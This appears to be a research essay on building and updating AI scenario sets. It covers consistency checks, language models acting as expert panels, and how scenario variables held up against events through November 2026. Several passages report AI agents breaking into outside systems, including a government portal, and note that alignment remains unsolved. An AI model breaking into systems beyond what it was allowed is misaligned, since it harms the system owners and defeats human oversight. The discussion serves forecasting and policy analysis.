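Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified oil crisis. The variables are whether a cartel of oil producers stays united and whether its region is at war. In one sequence, war breaks out, an oil importer resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In another, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. Of the 14 possible sequences of up to three events, including the one with no events, only these two pass all the tests. Reaching a future with a divided cartel and a region at war takes at least four events, so the program cannot find it when limited to three.

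The program translates the events and tests into logical rules, with a copy of every variable at each step. A solver then searches for sequences that satisfy all the rules and returns one for each distinct outcome. The resulting scenarios have different outcomes but may follow similar paths. The four-event future can begin with either the war or the split, and Abdelwahed and colleagues count both orders as the same scenario.

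An AI version would have the same problem with "accelerates, few, wide, none". It would return only one of the two routes to that outcome, usually whichever the solver found first. The analyst could make the routes count as different outcomes by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether acceleration came before the number of developers fell, but would have to know in advance that this order matters.

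Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on wars among six countries, starting from data for 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With 65 types of event and a budget of five, the program found eight outcomes in about eight seconds on a laptop. Five pairs went to war in at least one outcome. Three of those pairs exchanged strikes by 1 January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

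Five pairs chosen at random from the 15 would include all three wars about 2 percent of the time. But all three wars came from the seven pairs that the starting data already marked as hostile or tense, and five pairs chosen at random from those seven would include all three 29 percent of the time. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test.

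The comparison also covers only the outcomes. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, although the starting data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine and a trading partner of Russia. In the scenario that ends with a war only between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first. A diplomat relying on these paths would have watched for the wrong events.

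The second trial, on disrupted shipping routes, had similar results. At the Panama Canal, the program correctly found that shipping lines would divert cargo, but it attributed this to a blocked canal and sent the ships around South America. The real cause was drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved containers across Panama by rail, which the model didn't include. For the Suez Canal, the program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, even with a budget of seven, because they required too long a chain of events.

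AI would be harder to model than conflicts between states, for which political scientists already had a standard list of event types. The shipping model needed 17 actions that the researchers collected from several sources, and AI analysts would likewise have to write their own list, including what a company needs before it can automate research and what happens to its rivals when it does. They could then update the starting situation and rerun the search whenever a new AI model came out, which no workshop could match. But the budget is measured in events rather than months, so a five-event path to accelerating progress could take one year or five.

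### The date of arrival

The same technology can have very different effects depending on when it arrives. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, illustrate this by imagining that several countries had developed atomic bombs in the early 1930s. The bombs would have appeared during the Great Depression, amid the rise of Hitler and Japan's expansion in Asia, instead of at the end of a world war. They conclude only that the later 1930s and the rest of the century would have looked drastically different, without claiming to know whether this would have led to earlier use or to deterrence.

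They therefore propose making two sets of scenarios, one for AI and one for the society or organisation around it, and then "injecting" each AI scenario into different contexts. This resembles adding social variables to the OECD's trajectories. Unlike a consistency check, it is used to work out what would happen when an AI scenario and a context came together.

The atomic bomb also shows why analysts can't pair any arrival date with any context. Fear of a German bomb prompted American research, and the war drove the Manhattan Project. For the bomb to arrive in the early 1930s, a government would have needed some other reason to spend so much. In an AI scenario, the rivalry between powers that makes an early breakthrough dangerous may also make it happen sooner.

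Virmajoki and Laakkonen apply their argument about timing only loosely. Their table of time horizons pairs incremental AI with the next five years, possible breakthroughs with the following ten, and transformative AI with the period after that. The table omits the case most like their example of an early atomic bomb, in which transformative AI arrives within five years, while institutions are still much as they are today. Their worked example, about AI tools in universities, combines two levels of technology with two kinds of university but does not vary the date.

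Their argument still exposes a weakness in scenario sets that fix only the end date. If AI became able to do most remote office work in 2027, employers, courts and criminals would have three years to adapt by 2030, but they would have hardly any time if this happened in December 2029. An assessment of capability in 2030 would give the same score in both cases. The British scenarios date some events, but each gives only one history, and the 2023 check covered only the 2030 end states.

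A modest remedy is to describe each future at two dates. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses this kind of structure, defining a pathway as a sequence of scenarios with one state per variable in each period. For the AI example, the two routes would look like this:

| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration first | accelerates, many, narrow, none | accelerates, few, wide, none |
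| Acceleration last | continues, few, wide, none | accelerates, few, wide, none |

Treating each variable at each date as separate gives eight variables and 36² = 1,296 possible pathways. The group would have to judge 174 pairs of states: 37 within each year and 100 between the years. At one minute each, this would take just under three hours. The group could also allow "accelerates" with "binding" in 2028 but exclude that pair in 2030, if it thought two years were enough for an agreement to take effect.

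## Language models and crowds as sources of consistency judgements

Describing the small AI example at two dates raised its number of pairs from 37 to 174. Cross-impact balance needs more judgements still, because experts score every pair in both directions. For n variables with m states each:

scores = n × (n − 1) × m²

The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no variables would need 288 scores, and the British government's six variables with five levels each would need 750. At one minute per score, a panel of ten would spend 125 working hours in total scoring the British variables, not counting time to discuss disagreements.

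Assembling the panel takes longer than the scoring. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. They add that studies rarely have the money to reconvene a panel when the evidence changes. At the pace the Government Office for Science reports for 2024 to 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months. A table of scores about AI can therefore be out of date before the experts finish it, and researchers have looked for cheaper sources of judgement.

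### Five experts played by one model

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew Ross and Alan Ross replace the expert panel with a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Their paper, dated 1 April 2026 and not peer-reviewed, covers Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed these experts to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly, but the experts had to settle on one answer per item. The simulated experts chose 15 variables with three states each, which require 1,890 scores.

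The simulated experts also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross use these levels to reflect uncertainty about the scores in the scenarios. In each run, the program draws a random value around the agreed score, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. These standard deviations grow by up to half for later years. If the draws follow a normal distribution, a score of +1 at the lowest confidence becomes negative in about a quarter of runs, rising to about a third by 2050. At the highest confidence, the same score almost never changes sign.

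The program made 10,000 runs. In each, it summed the scores as Weimer-Jehle prescribes, added further random shocks, and moved from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. The main result is the share of runs in each state at each date, and the share on course for net-zero emissions grows towards 2050. With so many runs, the sampling error of a share is at most about one percentage point, but this doesn't measure the quality of the scores. If the model overrates the effect of policy throughout the table, random errors that vary independently from cell to cell won't reproduce that mistake, however many runs the program makes.

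Some scores also had no effect. The simulated experts judged that poor progress on emissions would lead governments to tighten their policies. But they had decided that the strictness of policy should change between periods according to fixed probabilities, and the scores could not override those changes. In the chosen pathway, policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw. An AI study that treated international agreement this way would leave out the effect of dangerous progress on regulation, the feedback most important to examine.

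Gemini also chose the pathway, this time playing ten stakeholders who compared four candidates under instructions that favoured reaching net zero by 2050. The resulting narrative puts the decisive shift in 2035, but emissions stay flat through 2040 in the description of the numbers. The simulated experts' own plausibility review did not remove this conflict, although a reader can trace any decision in the more than 250,000 words of discussion transcript.

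Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with those of human experts. They present the study as a proof of concept, warn that a consistent configuration may not make a coherent story, and note that people can step in at any stage. They also say the method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost, which would help countries that can't afford expert panels.

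### How far models agree with experts

Lorenz and Fritz compared models with people on estimates of probabilities and quantities, not on cross-impact scores. They put questions from earlier studies to panels of five simulated experts. In one of those studies, two groups of cybersecurity specialists had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

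Agreement was weaker for questions further from known cases. Both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres for the sea level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Scenario builders mostly ask about conditions that nobody has observed, so these results are more relevant to them than the close match on malware.

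Models also err in different directions, so analysts cannot apply a single correction. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated the malware risk as higher than the human experts did. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models followed broadly the same trends as senior security professionals but gave consistently lower average ratings.

Assigning different roles to one model adds little variety to its answers. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first answers differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the panel's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Gemini's five simulated energy experts were therefore probably much closer to one opinion than to five. Ross and Ross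 mention in a footnote that a different model could play each expert, and these figures support doing so.

The ransomware study also showed a clear benefit of written reasons. Both models gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. Most of the simulated experts had averaged over all successful attacks, including the majority in which the victim pays nothing, but the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and most of the gap disappeared. Putting the corrected question to a human panel that had already disbanded would have been harder.

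### Arguments from a model, decisions by people

Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave a language model a smaller part in their study of human technology a thousand years from now. They asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess each pair first and give short arguments for and against its consistency. The researchers then reviewed the assessments and corrected those they disagreed with, using a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They checked society and technology separately.

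| | Society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 | 5 |
| Configurations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs judged | 20 | 113 |
| Lowest score kept | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs rejected | 8 | 50 |
| Configurations left | 3 | 11 |

Combining the two fields gives 16 × 360 = 5,760 configurations. The checks reduced these to 3 × 11 = 33. The researchers then judged for themselves which societies and technologies had compatible values and worldviews. This left 16 configurations, which they merged into ten scenarios.

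Part of the reduction came from a stricter threshold. Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept pairs with a score of 2 in the society table but excluded them from the technology table because they wanted a smaller set to work with. This removed pairs they considered moderately consistent along with the impossible ones. These exclusions came from the researchers' threshold, not from the model or the people reviewing it, which shows that careful judgements can still lead to arbitrary exclusions.

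Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them significant time but made some erroneous assessments. They don't say which assessments they overruled or how many, and a later team would need the number to decide how much to check. If the researchers corrected five of the 133 assessments, spot checks might be enough, but if they corrected 50, the later team would have to review every pair as carefully as if it had not used Claude. The time saved is also hard to interpret. At one minute each, people could judge 133 pairs in a little over two hours, so Claude presumably helped most by writing out the arguments, which few groups have the patience to do.

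Claude made the first assessments, and its descriptions prompted the researchers to group similar technology configurations. They say, however, that they used the model only to describe combinations and did the reasoning themselves. Having the model go first may bias the human judgements. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a noticeable anchoring bias in experts who sorted documents on AI policy in India with a model's suggestions in front of them, meaning that their judgements shifted towards the suggestions. A group can reduce this risk by scoring the pairs before reading the model's arguments, and then changing a score only if an argument contains something the group had missed.

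### Fourteen volunteers and seven variables

Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, sought more people instead of replacing them in a study of renewable energy adoption. They extracted 36 factors from 81 articles selected through a search. These factors can influence one another in up to 36 × 35 = 1,260 ways, far too many to put to volunteers, so they took the strengths of the influences from statistical models in the articles. A program then traced direct and indirect effects and selected the seven factors that drive the system most or are most critical and uncertain, including awareness, ease of use and perceived cost.

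Thompson and colleagues recruited experts through a post on the social network X. In two weeks, they found 31 people who met criteria such as five years' experience in the field or a published article, but only 14 finished the survey. The researchers suggest that the length and difficulty of the task discouraged the others. Even with only seven factors and two states each, there are 168 cells to fill. Kilian and his colleagues got more responses with much shorter surveys, but they didn't ask whether states belonged together.

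The median scores produced two consistent scenarios, one with all seven factors high and one with all seven low. In the published table, a high state always promotes the high state of every other factor, and a low state never does. Any table with that pattern makes both scenarios consistent, however weak or strong the individual influences are. The volunteers' judgements of strength could therefore affect only the consistency of scenarios that mixed high and low states, and none of those were consistent.

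Thompson and colleagues loosened the consistency threshold until a mixed scenario appeared, because the literature recommends at least three scenarios. They suggest the mixed scenario may give a more realistic view of the future. In the published scores, four of its seven states each score two points lower than their alternatives. The scenario could still be useful, since the world need not be in balance, but the experts' scores are evidence against it.

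The researchers tested the survey tool with two interface designers and ten social media users, and otherwise validated the method only by applying it to this one case. They did not compare the result with a conventional panel or with later events. They acknowledge that scenarios with everything high or everything low were predictable, but reply that the case only demonstrates a method that others can apply to more complex subjects. They also want future work to measure the volunteers' time, because a method that is quick for its organisers may still take the volunteers a long time.

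Of the method's steps, reducing the factors would transfer worst to AI. It relies on a large literature that has already measured the relationships, and Thompson and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to use in emerging fields. Nobody can estimate statistically how a binding agreement affects the gap between open-weight and closed models when no such agreement exists. Even for renewable energy, the procedure dropped government policy, financial support and infrastructure, which a ministry would surely want to include.

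### Fresh scores for an AI scenario set

The Centre for Future Generations had to revise its scenarios after DeepSeek's release without another round of expert feedback. A panel of language models could have solved this problem by rescoring all 288 cells within days.

However, someone would have had to tell the models what had happened. GPT-5.1's training knowledge ends in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1's in January 2025. When *Scalable Delphi* appeared in February 2026, GPT-5.1's knowledge of AI was 17 months out of date. A briefing can close part of this gap. After Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the sea-level questions, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent. But whoever writes the briefing decides which developments count, and may overlook the same ones the original analysts did.

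New AI systems are also difficult to judge by comparison with older ones. In another test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the success rate of one AI agent on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the models to estimate it from the results of the others. The estimates were very good overall, but on one benchmark the largest errors occurred where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent whose results the models were given. Scenarios in which progress accelerates involve systems that outperform earlier ones in this way.

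A language model with outdated knowledge may also reproduce outdated opinions. In 2023, the British government's experts associated powerful AI with control by a few large companies, and much of the writing about AI at the time presumably did too. A model trained on those texts may reproduce the association with a fluent explanation. Its training data may also include earlier scenario sets, in which case its agreement with them would confirm nothing. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this overlap in their cybersecurity comparisons by choosing expert studies published after the models' training ended. Analysts of AI could put the same questions to models with different training cutoff dates and check whether the scores change.

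Language models may also lack independence. The Centre for Future Generations excluded experts with direct ties to industry, but the models in these studies come from companies whose future is the subject of any AI scenario. The energy and sea-level cases can't show whether a model's judgements favour its maker, so that would need testing.

The British office could not have learned from rescoring that it should separate job losses from adoption, because new scores would only have updated the judgements about the combined variable. Language models can propose variables, as Gemini did for the energy study, and asking several of them what a list leaves out takes very little effort. But a proposed variable is useful only once someone defines its states, and the old table has no scores for it. Adding a seventh variable with five levels to the British set would require 300 new scores.

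Models could do much of that work if people knew which results to check. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between models is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread within a panel after discussion. Analysts could therefore have several models score the whole table, then give a human panel the cells on which the models differ most and those where a one-point change would add or remove a scenario. The panel should also check a random sample of the remaining cells, because models trained on similar texts can all make the same mistake.

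## How the chosen variables held up against events to late 2026

Updating the scores keeps a scenario set current only if its variables still describe what is happening. The Centre for Future Generations published a threshold for each of its nine yes-or-no variables, so anyone can test whether they do. The centre stopped taking in new material in April 2025. The verdicts below apply its thresholds to the situation in late November 2026, 19 months later.

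| Variable | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | probably met | agents handle far more than five steps, though not always reliably |
| Automated research | probably not met | no sustained twofold speed-up, let alone threefold |
| Guardrails | undecidable | no known disaster, but no proof that safeguards prevented one |
| Scalable alignment | not met | no reliable method even for today's systems |
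| Narrow US lead | met | Chinese models follow within months |
| Clear front-runner | not met | the leading developers are close together |
| Powerful open-weight models | undecidable | the threshold counts training operations, which developers need not publish |
| US–China rivalry | undecidable | the purpose of government projects is hard to establish |
| Multilateral agreement | not met | two governments are talking, without binding limits |

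The centre defines useful agents as those that reliably complete desk tasks of more than five steps and roughly match people on "all relevant benchmarks". It names two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that take web searches and other tools to answer) and WebArena (tasks on realistic websites). The first requirement is nearly settled. METR's figure of 12 hours for February 2026 implies tasks of far more than five steps, but it is based on a 50% success rate, which is not reliable, and the Government Office for Science still counts errors among the key technical problems. Even in its slowest trajectory, the office expects AI to match a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks by 2030. The second requirement may never be settled, because researchers write harder benchmarks once systems do well on the old ones, so a strict reader could still answer "no" long after employers had given agents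 ordinary office work.

For automated research, the threshold is a threefold speed-up of the whole process. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This doesn't quite settle whether the threshold has been met, because the centre's definition concerns what agents could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Scarce chips or slow decisions might hold back a laboratory that has capable agents, and the British office expects human decisions to become the bottleneck in highly automated laboratories. But developers have strong reasons to use such agents, so it seems unlikely that agents could speed up research much more than they already do.

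Scalable alignment has clearly not been achieved, though success would be hard to confirm. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that no known method reliably aligns even current models with their operators' intentions.

The office also described the leading systems as closely tied in capability, which rules out a developer with a year's lead. Chinese open-weight models have been close behind the best systems since January 2025. The office estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, which makes the American lead narrow by the centre's standard. But this estimate comes from a 2025 analysis and compares released models, so it would understate the lead of a company that kept a much better model to itself.

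### Talks without a treaty

The last variable has changed the least, though it has produced the most news. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House said would meet by November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

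On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, explained the purpose of the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives two practical aims, neither of which would restrict what anyone may build: exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and setting up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

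Trump then told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* contrasts this with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who called the lack of global governance an enormous risk. A day later Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers the use of AI, not its development. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

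More countries signed a 15 November declaration on sensitive technologies and secure supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists ten signatories, including the United States, Britain, India and Japan, but not China or any EU member. The centre's variable requires at least 20 signatories, including China and the EU, and binding limits on powerful models.

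The answer is thus still a clear "no", as it was in April 2025, before any of these talks. In the small AI example used earlier to explain the method, the military understanding would have moved the state for agreements from "none" to "partial". The centre had written in its background paper that deep cooperation between the two powers was unlikely without significant accidents or misuse. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Even so, the two governments have gone no further than talks, an alert channel and one unexplained understanding.

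### Three undecidable thresholds

The guardrails variable concerns whether safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent misuse on an enormous scale. People have already misused AI successfully on a smaller scale. The Government Office for Science cites two 2025 reports by Anthropic, one on a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the other on North Korean operatives who used AI to fraudulently get jobs at large American companies. The Office mentions no damage near the centre's threshold of $100 billion. A shift of more than 3 percent in an election would also count, but nobody can measure that shift by rerunning the election without AI.

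The break-ins by AI agents don't fit this variable, because no person misused the agents. They are evidence that alignment remains unsolved, but the answer on whether it is solved was already "no", so some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 changed none of the nine answers.

The variable for open-weight models fails for a different reason. Its threshold of 10²⁷ training operations was more than twice the largest run of 2024, but algorithms also improve. The Centre for Future Generations estimates in its background paper that they become about three times as efficient every year, which means that after 19 months a developer could reach the same performance with much less computation:

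10²⁷ ÷ 3^(19/12) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

An open-weight model in late 2026 could therefore be as capable as the centre had in mind while using less than a fifth of the computation. The centre noted in its background paper that DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o with a fraction of the training compute. If "powerful" meant no more than six months behind the best closed model, the variable would count as met on the British estimate.

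US–China rivalry requires both governments to have launched big projects to win a decisive strategic advantage. China may qualify, since the Government Office for Science describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as effectively public-private partnerships. It describes the leading American developers as private companies with military contracts worth millions, and they become full partners of their government only in its Take-Off scenario. The Straits Times reports that Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, including chips rented in data centres abroad. These controls hold a rival back, but they aren't the kind of project the centre described. The motive is even harder to verify. Bessent speaks of a competition for AI supremacy, which may or may not mean a decisive strategic advantage, and the centre acknowledged in April 2025 that both countries' ultimate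 aims were unclear.

### From 210 configurations to 30

Suppose a planner treats three of the nine answers as settled: agents are useful, the American lead is narrow, and there is no clear front-runner. Six open variables remain, so the field shrinks from 512 configurations to 2⁶ = 64. The centre's published exclusions had left 210 configurations, of which 30 fit the three settled answers:

3 × 2 × 5 = 30

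The 30 configurations come from multiplying the 3 permitted combinations of open-weight models and guardrails, the 2 options of an agreement or none, and the 5 permitted combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. A group could read 30 configurations in an afternoon but could hardly read 210.

This saving is safe only if the answers stay the same until the end of the period. Useful agents are unlikely to become useless by 2030, but the other two answers could easily change. If the chip restrictions work, the American lead could grow beyond a year. If progress slows, China could take the lead, a possibility the British office raises for its Slow Burn scenario. One company might automate its research first and pull far ahead. Leaving the American lead open doubles the 30 configurations to 60, and leaving the front-runner open as well gives 105. A planner should therefore record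 when each variable was treated as settled and what would reopen it.

A more serious problem is that none of the 30 configurations describes late 2026. The centre had excluded every configuration that combines unautomated AI research with unsolved alignment, and by the verdicts above, both conditions hold. If the planner adds only "alignment unsolved" to the three settled answers, 12 configurations remain, and AI research is automated in all of them.

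The centre's reason for the exclusion was that alignment matters less while AI is less capable, and this has not held up. In 2026, agents broke into outside systems and laboratories paused training, even though research had not been automated on the required scale. Governments had to deal with the combination the centre had excluded. The centre can fairly reply that it was choosing futures rather than describing the present. Some company may automate research before 2030, and the Plateau and Big AI stories do include worlds like that of 2026 despite the exclusion.

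### Discarded variables that mattered

Two of the variables that the Centre for Future Generations dropped have also proved important. The first was whether more than a billion people would use AI every week. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when the centre finished its work. By October 2025 it had 800 million, and the number had doubled about every seven months for two years, according to the Government Office for Science. At that pace, ChatGPT would have passed a billion around the start of 2026, and the threshold also counts users of other AI systems.

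The centre had dropped uptake because it seemed to follow from other variables. It expected, for example, that companies would find AI hard to sell if its guardrails failed, and that an arms race would lead them to put off commercial products. But the number of users grew eightfold in about two years, even though there was no reliable method of alignment and developers were competing fiercely. Uptake evidently depends less on the other variables than the centre assumed, which is a good argument for making it a separate variable, as the British did.

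The threshold would still need revision, because a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as much as a company that runs its accounts with agents. AI can have a billion users while business adoption remains shallow, as in Britain, where only about a quarter of firms use it.

The second discarded variable was whether a leading company would pass a level of dangerous ability without the protections its own safety policy requires. Such a policy lists these levels and the protections that must be in place before the company builds or releases a model at each one. The British office reports that systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, citing an Anthropic finding that they "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". Crossing a threshold does not make the variable true if the protections are in place, and outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account of whether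 they are.

The centre was unsure whether a company in this position would stop or find a way to carry on, and dropped the variable because a stop seemed to matter mainly through its effect on other variables. The pauses of 2026 show that a stop also matters in itself. A government deciding whether to regulate needs to know whether developers will stop work when something goes wrong, and for how long, even if stopping doesn't affect which company leads or the prospects of a treaty. A definition based on conduct would also be easier to apply than one based on internal policies, which companies can rewrite. For instance, the variable could be true if a leading developer had suspended its largest training runs for at least a month for safety reasons.

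### The British axes in the summer of 2026

The Government Office for Science published its new set on 15 June 2026, so the summer's events were an early test of the six revised variables. The table also includes the main diplomatic events of the autumn.

| Event | Variable that registers it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside systems | security | down |
| Laboratories pause training | none | – |
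| United States and China agree on an alert channel | global cooperation | up |
| United States tightens chip restrictions | global cooperation | down |

The security variable captures the break-ins well. The low end of its scale describes systems that act in unintended ways and evade human control, and control is one of the four topics the office examines under security. It is less clear how far the score should fall, because the scale distinguishes "often" from "less frequent" without giving numbers.

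The pauses don't fit under any of the variables. The low end of capability begins with constraints that slow progress, but none of the office's eight capability topics, which include computing power, data, algorithms and automated research, covers a developer's decision to stop. Distribution and model access includes "contained releases", which would cover a finished model that a company withholds but not a training run that it suspends. A pause is also a safety measure, but the security score reflects how systems behave and how people misuse them, not how developers respond. The rule excluding British policy from the scenarios doesn't explain the gap, because companies made the decisions to pause.

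Omitting voluntary pauses is defensible because the axes describe the world in 2030, and a pause of a few weeks in 2026 may have no visible effect by then. If pauses became long or frequent, capability would be lower and the score would reflect that. But the score would not show that the slowdown was voluntary and could end as soon as one developer changed its mind.

The global cooperation score combines agreements between countries, conflict between them and the stability of supply chains, so the two diplomatic events move it in opposite directions. Within a few days in November, the United States restricted a rival's access to chips and discussed shared safeguards with it. A score of 2 or 3 might be a fair average, but two countries that neither cooperate nor compete would get the same score.

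To handle events outside its axes, the office suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock: policies that fail, trends that stop, and events nobody expected. In one of its examples, a company gains an edge and the others unexpectedly fail to catch up. Officials could add "leading laboratories stop training for six months" to any of the five scenarios and ask whether their plans would still work. But each department chooses its own shocks, so a development that matters to all of them may come up in only one workshop.

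### Four ways a structure dates

These cases involve four different faults, each with its own repair. The table shows how each repair would affect a set of nine yes-or-no variables, which has 512 configurations and 144 pairs of states.

| Fault | Example | Repair | Configurations afterwards | Pairs to judge anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a variable is settled | useful agents | treat its state as given | 256 | 0 |
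| a threshold loses its meaning | 10²⁷ operations for open-weight models | redefine it | 512 | 32 |
| a driver is missing | developers' own pauses | add a variable | 1,024 | 36 |
| states are too coarse | everything short of a binding treaty counts as "no" | split "no" into "none" and "partial" | 768 | 32 |

At one minute per pair, no single repair would take a group more than 40 minutes, even with all the judgements included. Most of the effort would go into noticing the fault, rewriting the scenarios and persuading users to redo plans based on the old ones.

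Keeping a variable after events have settled it wastes half the configurations on worlds that can no longer occur, but removing it too early hides outcomes that are still possible. Britain's health department treated high capability as given and set aside the two scenarios with a slowdown, so its plans have not been tested against one. Instead of dropping a variable, analysts can raise its threshold. For example, "useful agents" could become agents that finish month-long projects without help, which nobody can take for granted yet. The British office did this in 2026 when it raised the bottom of its capability scale.

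A variable's loss of meaning is the hardest fault to notice, because the variable can still be measured. If every open-weight model stayed below 10²⁷ operations, a reader would wrongly conclude that powerful open models did not exist.

The 2022 study by Kilian and colleagues shows how a variable's states can become too coarse. Its first period for the arrival of high-level AI was "under 20 years", which in 2022 was a real contrast with the two later periods. The Government Office for Science now expects systems of roughly human ability in certain strategic fields within the next few years, and in its Take-Off scenario AI surpasses experts at almost everything from 2029. The difference between 2028 and 2038 is crucial for a planner today, but the study assigns both to the same state. Coarse states also make a variable slow to change. Evidence could shift the expected date by a decade without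 changing the state, just as three months of US–China diplomacy left the centre's variable for an agreement at "no".

When an event doesn't change the state of any variable, either a driver is missing or an existing variable's states are too broad. The pauses suggest a missing driver, because dividing the capability scale more finely would not show that developers had chosen to stop. For the alert channel, the centre already had the right variable, which suggests that its states were too broad.

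### The dispute over fixed structures

The British office argues for stability because it wants departments across government to plan from the same set of futures. If the transport ministry assumed mass unemployment and the treasury assumed full employment, their plans would conflict needlessly. The office also designed the set to last, so it describes broad outcomes in 2030 and leaves out individual models, which would soon be out of date. This has worked to some extent. The 2023 variables needed only modest changes in 2026, and that summer's break-ins fitted easily under security.

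A familiar structure also spares people from learning new terms and lets them compare one edition with the next. If the security score fell from 4 to 2 on an unchanged scale, ministers would know that experts had become more worried.

Critics of fixed structures worry that staff who gather evidence under six headings will overlook whatever doesn't fit them. Staff may file a pause in AI development under "constraints", where it looks like a shortage of chips, or leave it out altogether. A review may not correct this, because it begins with the existing list. A group that asks whether its old variables still capture the main uncertainties, as the British office did, can sincerely answer yes and still miss a seventh variable.

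The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly want different things. A shared baseline requires all departments to use the same version at the same time, but only comparison over time requires that version to stay the same for years. The office gave up much of that comparability in the British set when it moved the ends of the scales but kept the numbers.

Departments that use the same labels cannot always compare their scores either. The health department kept the office's variables but gave them new meanings. "Access" came to mean the ability to deploy AI at scale, and "global cooperation" came to mean whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much say it has over standards. These meanings suit a health service, but if the defence ministry used "global cooperation" to mean the risk of war, both departments could report a score of 2 while measuring unrelated things.

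It is therefore better to keep a structure fixed between announced editions and to change it openly in a new edition. Users then need a table that converts old states into new ones where possible and marks those that can't be converted. The worst option is to keep old names for new meanings, because the editions are then no longer comparable but still appear to be.

### Editions, indicators and constant updates

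Dated editions are the most common way to keep a scenario set current. The second set of British scenarios came more than two and a half years after the first. The Cascade Institute released three versions of its model of global crises within 12 months, and Germany's appliedAI Institute updated its three projections in August 2026. An edition gives experts time to review the whole set, and readers can tell from its date what it can't include. But the publication schedule may not match events. The British set appeared just before a summer whose events exposed a gap in it, and a department that trusts the publication date may not look for the gap until the next edition.

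A yearly edition would be a great improvement but would still be too infrequent for capability thresholds. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold between yearly editions. Politics can move more slowly. For example, the centre's answer on a multilateral agreement has stayed correct for 19 months. Capability thresholds could therefore be reviewed every few months and the other variables once a year.

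Between editions of a set of scenarios, users can track warning indicators to see which future is approaching. The British office tells users to ask what they would need to measure, but leaves them to find the measures. The Centre for Future Generations suggests two indicators, the size of the year's largest training run and scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR. A RE-Bench score of 0 means a system's solution is as good as the one it started from, and a score of 1 means it is as good as a strong reference solution.

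| | Value in 2024 | Slow scenarios | Fast scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations | grows 2.5 to 3 times a year | grows 3.25 to 3.5 times a year |
| RE-Bench score | 0.75 | rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year | rises by 0.2 to 0.25 a year |

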